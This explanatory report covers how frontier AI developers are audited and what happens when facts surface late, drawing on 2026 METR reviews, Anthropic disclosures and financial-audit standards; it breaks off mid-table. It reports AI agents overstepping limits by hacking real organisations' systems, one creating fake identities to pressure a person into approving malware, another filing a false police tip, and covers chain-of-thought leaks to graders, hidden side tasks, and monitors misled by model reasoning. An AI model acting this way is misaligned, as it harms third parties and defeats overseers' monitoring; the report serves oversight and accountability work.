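# Audits of frontier AI developers when undisclosed capabilities or compute use come to light

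## How frontier AI developers are audited and why facts surface late

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish claims about what their models can do and how safely they train and use them, but most of the evidence stays inside the company. An AI audit is an independent party's examination of a developer's safety claims and practices, using non-public information. A review is a narrower independent check of one claim or document, such as a developer's risk report on its own model. Regulators, customers, insurers and the public may then rely on the auditors' and reviewers' findings.

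Sometimes a fact relevant to an audit finding comes out when the audit is nearly over, or after the report is public. For example, someone may discover that a model has an ability nobody had tested for, or that a company used computing power on a training run it never declared. The auditor, the developer and the regulator then have to decide what to do about a report that may be wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit somewhat more strictly than the definition above. Under its definition, auditors verify the developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access" to what the company keeps private. Little of today's checking meets that standard, which is partly why facts come out late.

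### What developers disclose and who checks it

Capability results, such as how a model did on hacking or biology tests, usually appear in a system card, a document released with the model. Developers also describe their safeguards (filters, monitoring, access rules) and report some incidents in which a model misbehaved or a safeguard failed. A few disclose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

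Some developers also write a risk report, which draws a conclusion from this evidence. In its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described eight ways the model's own actions could contribute to a catastrophe, and argued that each adds little risk. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, checked the argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of the 16 had first said the model could, and changed their answers only after a follow-up.

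METR is one of a handful of outside checkers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, name two others: Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular, which tests offensive cyber skills. Developers also hold ISO and SOC 2 certificates, which cover information security. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety issues these testers found. As of December 2025, though, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance or over whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Assurance also largely excluded models that companies were using internally before release.

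Even within an audit's scope, outside assessors usually repeat only some of the developer's tests. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, assessors sometimes rerun a whole test suite but more often repeat only results that look surprising, bear directly on safety or sit near a threshold. Reruns take time and computing power, some methods are too sensitive to share, and a model's output varies from one run to the next. Assessors who repeat only selected results have a fair chance of missing an error in an unremarkable one.

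Much of this checking happens only if someone requests it. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers give it access to their models.

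### What a reviewer receives

For the 2026 review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted risk report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, through a shared chat channel and document comments. For a pilot review in 2025, METR had received similar documents, along with sample data from earlier alignment tests (METR 2025).

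METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic privately gave explanations that did not appear in the risk report. Anthropic also disclosed to METR that its runs of SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This left METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to suspect uncaught problems in the other experiments.

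Anthropic also held a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to limit to redactions in future. A reviewer in this position learns what the developer hands over or discloses when asked, and has no reliable way to notice a document that nobody mentioned.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest recent example of current practice is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with their participation. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

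Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Each company shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR also drew on a separate exercise, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and tested the software that monitors the company's agents.

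METR first prepared a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which did not need their approval. Under earlier arrangements, METR had submitted some evaluation reports to companies for approval. This time the companies saw a near-final draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

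METR acknowledges that the pilot was a weak way to hold companies accountable. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also withheld some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected these decisions. If METR flags no redactions on the front page, readers therefore learn something about its conclusions but less about everything the companies knew.

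METR designed the exercise to cover whole companies periodically, and it tentatively plans a similar one for late 2026. This is unusual in frontier AI, where the next review often has no set date.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader should expect an audit to catch. Each level defines the auditor's access, the audit's duration and what the auditor cannot detect.

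| Level | Duration | Typical access (cumulative) | Stated blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions from outside; chain of thought; a few internal documents; written company statements | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment |
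| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; compute allocation records; staff interviews; past incidents | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed compute accounting; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supply chains |
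| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Completely novel evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In the table, elicitation means the prompting, tooling or further training that testers use to find out what a model can do. Compute accounting means checking a developer's computing hardware, and how it was used, against the training and other work the developer has declared.

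Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs as a blind spot at both AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's attestations about training largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor sees compute allocation records and samples of logs, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it. A run that the company left out of its records would not show up in a sample of those records. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect major undisclosed runs starting at AAL-3, if the compute accounting is adequate. At AAL-4, they expect auditors to detect relatively small hidden runs as well.

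The upper levels do not yet exist in practice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice, thought AAL-2 feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and expected AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, with much uncertainty. METR assigned no level to its Frontier Risk Report. The report's company-wide scope looks like AAL-2, but its one-month window and dependence on what companies chose to supply look more like AAL-1.

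If an undeclared run comes to light after an audit at either of the lower levels, that does not by itself show that the auditor was careless, because the auditor never claimed to be able to find it. Anyone who took the finding to mean that no such run existed was relying on an assurance the audit did not give.

### Four dates and three kinds of late information

Four dates matter when new information arrives: the date the evidence describes, the date the auditor's work ended, the date of the report, and the date of discovery. The Opus 4.6 review had a short timeline. Anthropic shared its draft risk report on February 11, 2026, METR returned a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on March 3. METR finished its updated review and sent it for publication review on March 4, then published it on March 12 (METR, 2026). The gaps were wider for the Frontier Risk Report,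 which was published on May 19, 64 days after its assessment window closed on March 16. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so more than half of such an interval can pass before anyone outside reads a finding.

The evidence behind a finding can also be newer than the disclosure under review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that deals with AI automating research and development. METR would likely have disagreed that the catastrophic risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

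Now take an invented case. An auditor examines a model as it stood on March 1, stops work on March 31 and dates the report April 15. On June 10 somebody learns something new, and it could be any of these:

- **A late-discovered fact.** The model could already write working attack code in April, but the auditor did not know, or learned of it in the first days of April, too late to examine it.
- **A later change.** In May the developer connected the model to a new tool, and the ability dates from then.
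- **An omitted test.** The auditor had access to a version of the model without safety filters, needed to test it to support the finding, and never did.

Financial auditors have made these distinctions for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of US public companies. Its *AS 2905* covers facts that existed at the date of the report but reached the auditor afterwards. The auditor must act on such facts if they come to its attention, but has no duty to keep looking for them. *AS 2901*, which a new standard will replace on December 15, 2026, covers procedures that the auditor considered necessary at the time but left out. Such an omission is a defect in the work, but the finding may still be right. If the auditor then runs the missing test and discovers a fact that would have affected the report, AS 2905 applies.

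PCAOB's *AS 2801* recognises a class of events after the balance-sheet date that provide evidence about conditions that already existed on that date. By the same reasoning, a break-in by an AI agent in July may show what the model could already do in April.

AI audits face a difficulty that audits of company accounts mostly do not. Suppose the tester in June used a prompting method that nobody had invented in April. The model has not changed, so its response to that method was, in a sense, already settled in April, and the capability counts as late-discovered. If the tester also attached a new tool, some of the capability comes from the tool, and "later change" describes it better. Brundage and colleagues stress that filters, tool access and request routing can all change while the underlying model stays the same. Anyone classifying the June discovery therefore first has to establish which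 configuration was running in April.

### How late facts come out

Better elicitation is probably the most common way that a model's capabilities come to light late. A test score shows what a model did under one set of prompts and tools, and a more skilled tester may get better results from the same model. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 "clearly under-elicited" on one test of rare, deliberate failures and placed no confidence in the results. METR expected that further training could produce higher scores on SHADE-Arena.

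Incidents can reveal facts without any testing. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, and developers had privately reported other incidents to METR for its Frontier Risk Report. Searching old logs can then show whether the same behaviour happened before, provided the company kept and monitored the relevant records. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of activity in its coding tool, Claude Code, when METR recommended moving closer to 100%.

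Compute records can expose work that no model test would reveal. If the hardware was busy for longer than the declared projects can explain, the declaration is incomplete. Brundage and colleagues note that the company may have lost track of its own activities or may have tried to mislead. For the highest levels of assurance, they also propose random sampling of logs, protected channels for whistleblowers, and bounties for employees who report what the company has withheld. These proposals give little indication of how often insiders come forward today.

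The last route is the developer's own correction, as with SHADE-Arena. There the correction arrived while METR was still at work and could adjust its review. After publication the choice is harder, and few writers have argued it through for AI. Financial practice offers a starting point, since PCAOB's *AS 2905* provides for revised statements with a revised auditor's report, for revisions in the next report when that is imminent, and for a warning against reliance while a long investigation runs. Adapted to AI developers, that gives three responses:

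- **Reopening:** the auditor resumes the completed review and tests whether its finding still holds.
- **Deferral:** the finding stays in place, and the auditor examines the new fact in the next scheduled review.
- **Corrected disclosure:** the developer must amend what it told the public, the auditor or the regulator, whether or not anyone repeats the review.

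## Safety facts that surfaced late at AI companies in 2026

The best-documented cases from 2026 come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes more about its own failures than its rivals do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a trade-press account of the company's August risk report, noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The number of documented cases at each company is therefore poor evidence of which one makes the most mistakes.

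### Chain of thought exposed to grading

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, code or another model grades the attempt, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Anthropic tries to hide the model's chain of thought from the grader. If the grader can see it, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns good grades, making that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is about to do.

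Anthropic had disclosed one such leak in the system card for Opus 4.6. It affected under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. METR (2026) then reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report and disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of its alignment assessment, which tests whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR also recommended deeper investigation of misaligned reasoning that a model's written text might obscure.

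On April 7, less than four weeks after METR published that review, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger leak. The report covers Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had let grading code read the chain of thought in about 8% of that model's RL episodes, all of them in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but that passage gives no figure for either.

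Anthropic found the error itself, apparently while developing Mythos Preview, but its account gives no date for the discovery. Readers therefore cannot tell whether anyone at the company knew about the error before METR finished its Opus 4.6 review on March 4. Anthropic may have been slow to tell METR, or it may only have been slow to notice the error. Neither Anthropic's account nor Redwood's contains evidence of concealment.

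The leak is a late-discovered fact for the Opus 4.6 review because Anthropic had trained the model before METR examined the risk report. It also bears on the subject METR had wanted investigated further, though it is unclear how much it would have changed METR's conclusions. Anthropic does not know whether the leak significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason about a task without showing that reasoning in the text and its ability to keep a secret while writing. Anthropic's safety argument depends partly on its models being bad at both, since a model that cannot keep secrets would probably give itself away during testing.

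One worrying result came from SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden side tasks, where the rate of undetected success in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from roughly 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, so the rise does not show that the leak had any effect.

Redwood Research gave two reasons to think the damage was limited. First, Anthropic did not rely much on readable chains of thought for the claims in its risk report. Second, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guessed that accidental leaks were not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Both points make it less likely that the leak would overturn a finding about Opus 4.6, but neither replaces testing that model.

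Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It conceded that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. Anthropic amended the report on April 10, and its list of changes did not include the passage on the leak. Neither Anthropic's account of the error nor Redwood's mentions any revision of the Opus 4.6 risk report or of METR's review. Anthropic returned to the subject in its August risk report, according to the contents list in thezvi's commentary. Anthropic therefore corrected its disclosure about Opus 4.6 in a report on a different model, where a reader of the original could easily miss it.

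Redwood also argued that the larger leak should have been easy to catch, guessing from outside the company that noticing it in the older models should have taken a few person-hours. It suggested inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of episodes are exposed, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. The earlier leak exposed fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. An auditor with AAL-2 access could in principle run this check too, provided that the sampled training logs record what the grader received and the auditor knows to look.

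### The transcripts that a first search missed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All six were hacking exercises that should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

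Anthropic moved quickly once the search began. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, identified the three incidents the next day, and began notifying the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it could reach had not detected the activity themselves.

It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because it had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

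On September 9, Anthropic revised both the count and its interpretation of the incidents. It reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company had used an AI agent for that search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The earliest incidents in the July post dated from April.

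In the January run, the model accidentally made its assigned task impossible and tried eight times to exit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Unable to exit, it broke into a third party's machine and viewed one person's personal information. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the other three, partly because the model had tried to stop, though the company had not yet studied this incident in the same depth.

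After this discovery, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. The new set included training environments and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

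Finding the four known cases again is a useful but limited check, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The second stage also relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models. Anthropic had separately tested monitors that read the chain of thought and found that they would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The wider search shows that incidents as obvious as the first four are probably rare in Anthropic's records, but it is weaker evidence about incidents in which the model's reasoning gave an innocent explanation.

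Anthropic had begun to change its interpretation by August 31, when *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. On September 9, the company said it should not have made such strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

Anthropic changed its interpretation after experiments in which it restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the signs of a real system became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The internal research model, whose decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, kept attacking in most of the reruns, and Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. It now described the models as reckless in pursuit of their tasks and biased in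 how they read the evidence, though it found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to hide what they had done.

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The January incident also happened before METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report but came to light only afterwards. In that review, METR wrote that Anthropic's assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, which left the impression that more might be undetected. The January incident fits that suspicion, although it involved an early version of the model, not the released one.

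Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November, eight weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement. METR's November 5 report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is separate work (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

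The missed transcripts were an error, and Anthropic disclosed them between one and six weeks after finding them. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have if it hadn't needed to prepare a complete set of files for an outsider. The investigation that followed resembles a reopened review in its depth, but it covers the incidents. The agreement, as Anthropic described it, does not include revisiting METR's earlier finding on Opus 4.6.

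### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its first company-wide Risk Report in February 2026. Its second, published on August 14 and covering the period to July 15, corrected the first.

The correction concerned the platforms where contractors talk with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Since May 2025, Anthropic had deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons. On these platforms, a setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. The Next Web reported that this lasted until April 2026, by which time about 50,000 people had generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans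 for.

Anthropic then checked what the contractors had done with this access by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every message they had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the others and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

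Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. That conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, because staff read fewer than 100 of the 133 million exchanges. With the logs missing, Anthropic could check the exchanges only because it still had the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report. Although it found no harm, it has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

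In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a second failure on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. For roughly two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or reached customer data.

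Most news coverage focused on a different change. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. But it also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty. The decision was contested inside the company, according to a review of the draft that Anthropic commissioned from its own model, Mythos 5, and published with the report.

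thezvi thought "low" was right even if one accepted Anthropic's central arguments. He was less willing to accept the arguments themselves. One of them was that Anthropic's monitoring would notice if its models were behaving very badly. He objected that Anthropic had failed to notice real intrusions in its own tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The objection grew stronger in September, when Anthropic revealed that even the search it ran in response had missed an incident.

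The model's review of the draft also criticised Anthropic, describing one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. In April, Anthropic had said there was a low risk that such contamination distorted Mythos Preview's alignment tests. The Next Web's account does not establish which models the leaks affected, so it is unclear whether that judgement needs correcting. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said it would have addressed them in more detail with more time, and published anyway. The review put specific omissions on the public record, although a developer's own model is not an independent check on the developer.

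Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which appeared on October 20. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. Before the review appeared, Anthropic had already disclosed the fourth incident and withdrawn its July interpretation of the first three. A reviewer who works only from a fixed document will miss such developments unless the developer has already included them.

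On November 5, METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much greater access than before. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That finding described the company as it was 113 days before publication. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had since finished training two more internal models.

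### Error, slow reporting and concealment

A fact can surface late because the company did not know it, was slow to report it, or chose to withhold it. Telling these cases apart requires the date the company found out, which disclosures often leave vague.

| Late-discovered fact | When it happened | When the company found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought leak in Opus 4.6 | During training, before METR's review | Apparently during development of Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 |
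| Fourth test incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 9, 2026 |
| Contractor chats without biological filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | No exact date; the gap ended in April 2026 | August 14, 2026 |

Nearly all of the delay in the fourth incident came before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. With the contractor chats, however, if Anthropic discovered the gap when it ended in April, about four months passed before the public learned that February's rating had been wrong. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time searching the transcripts, and it may have told others privately. Still, anyone relying on the February report had no public reason to doubt it until the next one came out.

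The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists another delayed disclosure. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, 83 days later. Without knowing when Anthropic found out, it is unclear whether the company was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it.

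On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, so this was not another instance of the misconfiguration. The August notice did not show how persistent the model had been. On October 23 Anthropic published the results of its own review, which found that the model had created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware. Associated Press also reported Anthropic's finding that the model was very hard to divert once the attack had begun, even after being told that it was dealing with real people.

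The clearest evidence of a company choosing to withhold an incident, rather than being unaware of it or slow to investigate, concerns OpenAI. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Reuters' account supports the claim that OpenAI kept the incident from the public, but not that it hid the incident from an auditor or a regulator.

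The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9, and reported them to the Canadian government on September 28. Transluce considered the activity consistent with other behaviour it had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently link it to them. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. There is no evidence here that OpenAI knew about the attempts before Transluce reported them, so there is no basis for accusing it of concealment.

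None of these cases involved undeclared computing power. The closest evidence is reassuring but narrow. For its November report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic, METR received figures on training compute in many areas, along with internal test scores and about 15 staff interviews. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster progress. Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive, and redacted from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR used the compute figures to explain a trend, not to account for all of Anthropic's compute.

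## The case for reopening completed reviews

Most people who read an audit finding cannot check it, because the evidence is private. They accept the developer's claim because they trust the auditor that vouched for it. If the auditor later learns that the evidence was wrong and says nothing, readers go on trusting a judgement that the auditor may no longer hold. The auditor therefore has to test the finding again or tell people to stop relying on it.

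This argument is reconstructed from financial auditing, where standard-setters have turned it into rules. A careful auditor whom the developer misled has the same duty to reopen a review as a careless one, because their readers are equally exposed. The duty applies whenever the auditor can no longer vouch for a finding, even if the finding may still be true.

Financial auditors also have a selfish reason to act. Journal of Accountancy's *What now?* (2015) reported that roughly a quarter of the audit claims against accounting firms in one large US insurance programme came from third parties, such as lenders and investors. An auditor who learns of a problem and fails to warn these third parties gives them grounds for a claim.

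### How US financial auditors handle a late-discovered fact

Under PCAOB's AS 2905, the auditor need not go looking for problems after the report date, but it must act when it receives information that it would have investigated during the audit, given what the information is and where it came from. An anonymous rumour might not qualify, but a letter from the company's former head of finance probably would. The steps are then as follows:

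1. The auditor finds out, as soon as practicable, whether the information is reliable and whether the fact already existed at the date of the report. It discusses the matter with the client, if necessary with the board, and asks for cooperation.
2. If the fact is real, old enough and material, the auditor advises the client to tell the people who rely on the report.
3. If the effect is quick to work out, the client issues revised accounts with a revised auditor's report, and usually explains the reason in a note. If the next report is imminent, the correction can go there.
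4. If the effect would take a long investigation to work out, but a revision looks necessary, the client issues a non-reliance notice. It tells users to stop relying on the accounts and the auditor's report, and promises revised versions when the investigation ends.
5. The auditor checks that the client has made the disclosure.

If the client refuses, the auditor notifies every board member and warns that it will act alone. Unless its lawyer recommends otherwise, the auditor then tells the client to stop associating the audit report with the accounts, and tells regulators and every user it knows of to stop relying on the report. Auditors rarely know who all the shareholders are, so the PCAOB accepts that writing to a regulator is usually the only practical way to reach them.

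The auditor may tell outsiders more if it has confirmed the information. In that case, it describes the new fact and the effect on its report, precisely and without commenting on anyone's motives. If the client blocked the investigation, the auditor may still warn outsiders, without giving details, that it has received information the client would not help to substantiate, and that nobody should rely on the report if the information is true. It may issue this warning only if it believes the accounts are likely to be misleading.

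PCAOB's *AI 22* ("AI" stands for auditing interpretation) confirms that an auditor who has resigned or been dismissed must still establish whether the information is reliable and whether the fact existed at the report date. Without that rule, a company could end an awkward inquiry by changing auditors.

An auditor can reopen a review without repeating the whole audit. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a parallel standard from the American Institute of CPAs lets the auditor put two dates on a reissued report, the original date for most of the work and a later one for only the revised information. An AI auditor could do the same by retesting one claim and leaving the original date on everything else.

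### Applying the same steps to an AI review

Anthropic's chain-of-thought leak is a useful test case. The company disclosed it about a month after METR finished its Opus 4.6 review. The first step would have been easy for METR, because the information came from Anthropic and the leak happened before the review.

The effect would have been much harder to establish. METR would have needed to know how much of Opus 4.6's training the error had exposed, which Anthropic's account did not include, and perhaps to run new tests of the model. In the meantime, it would have had no clear reason under AS 2905 to warn anyone, because the non-reliance notice is for cases where a revision already looks necessary. An auditor who only suspects a problem investigates in private while readers continue to use the old finding.

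An AI auditor would also find it harder than a financial auditor would to act without the client's cooperation. If the developer can veto publication, as Anthropic could with METR's March and October reviews, the auditor might need the developer's permission to withdraw a finding. For reopening to work, the contract would have to let the auditor publish at least the bare warning that the PCAOB allows when a client will not cooperate. It would also have to give the auditor access to the old model and its records after the review ends, even if the developer has since hired another auditor.

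### Defects in the auditor's own work

Sometimes the developer disclosed everything and the auditor did too little. From December 15, 2026, the PCAOB's revised auditing standard AS 2901 will cover any audit deficiency found after the report is issued, not only omitted procedures.

Under the revised standard, an auditor who lacked enough evidence for its opinion must either obtain it now or prevent further reliance on its report, using the notices described in AS 2905. For lesser deficiencies, the auditor chooses a response that fits their nature and severity. The standard does not apply if it is probable that nobody is relying on the report, but a report included in a company's latest required filing normally counts as relied upon.

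Unlike AS 2905, this standard can apply when nobody has learned anything new about the company. An AI auditor that had skipped a necessary test of a model without its safety filters would have to run the test or withdraw its support for the finding, even if nobody had found a dangerous ability.

Elicitation makes the distinction harder to apply. An auditor who used weaker prompting methods than its peers at the time arguably did deficient work, but one who missed an ability that only later methods could reveal did not. AI auditing lacks the detailed, widely accepted criteria that would settle such cases, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, so it will often be unclear whether an auditor fell short.

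This duty could also apply to a light review. Also from December 15, the PCAOB requires auditors to address deficiencies in certain review reports on brokers and dealers, and these reviews involve less work than an audit. This matters for AI because most outside checks on developers are reviews. A reviewer can still limit its scope openly, as METR did in its October review. Readers then know how little evidence supports the finding, and the reviewer has no undisclosed deficiency to correct.

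PCAOB's *A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024) reports that in about 40% of the public-company financial audits its staff inspected for 2022, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The rate had risen by 11 percentage points in two years. These deficiencies do not show that the accounts were wrong, and the inspected audits may not represent all audits. But if someone inspected AI audits as closely, auditors would probably have to reopen many of them.

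### Findings that lapse when their conditions fail

Financial auditors decide case by case whether an old finding still holds. Brundage and colleagues propose settling part of that question in advance for AI. Each certification would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the developer deploys the model. It would also state how large a change would require a new evaluation. If a condition failed, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it. A simpler variant would give each certification an expiry date.

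Brundage and colleagues cite similar arrangements in other fields. Organisations with information-security certificates must maintain their controls continuously, and aviation organisations must seek an amendment to their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. For AI, Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker where an oversight body would list each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

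Validity conditions differ from reopening by judgement mainly because the finding loses its status before the auditor investigates. When an auditor reopens by judgement, the original finding normally stands until the auditor decides that it shouldn't. Under validity conditions, a slow investigation harms the developer more than it harms readers, so the developer has a reason to supply evidence quickly.

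Agreeing in advance on conditions for reopening a review also leaves the auditor less room to avoid an awkward decision. An auditor that needs good working relationships with developers, as METR does, may find it easier to apply a condition the developer accepted months earlier than to announce on its own initiative that it no longer trusts its finding.

Brundage and colleagues mostly discuss later changes, such as model updates. To extend the idea to facts discovered late, the auditor would also have to write down what it assumed about the past. The conditions below are invented, but the facts come from Anthropic's 2026 disclosures.

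| Possible condition | Fact that would have broken it |
|---|---|
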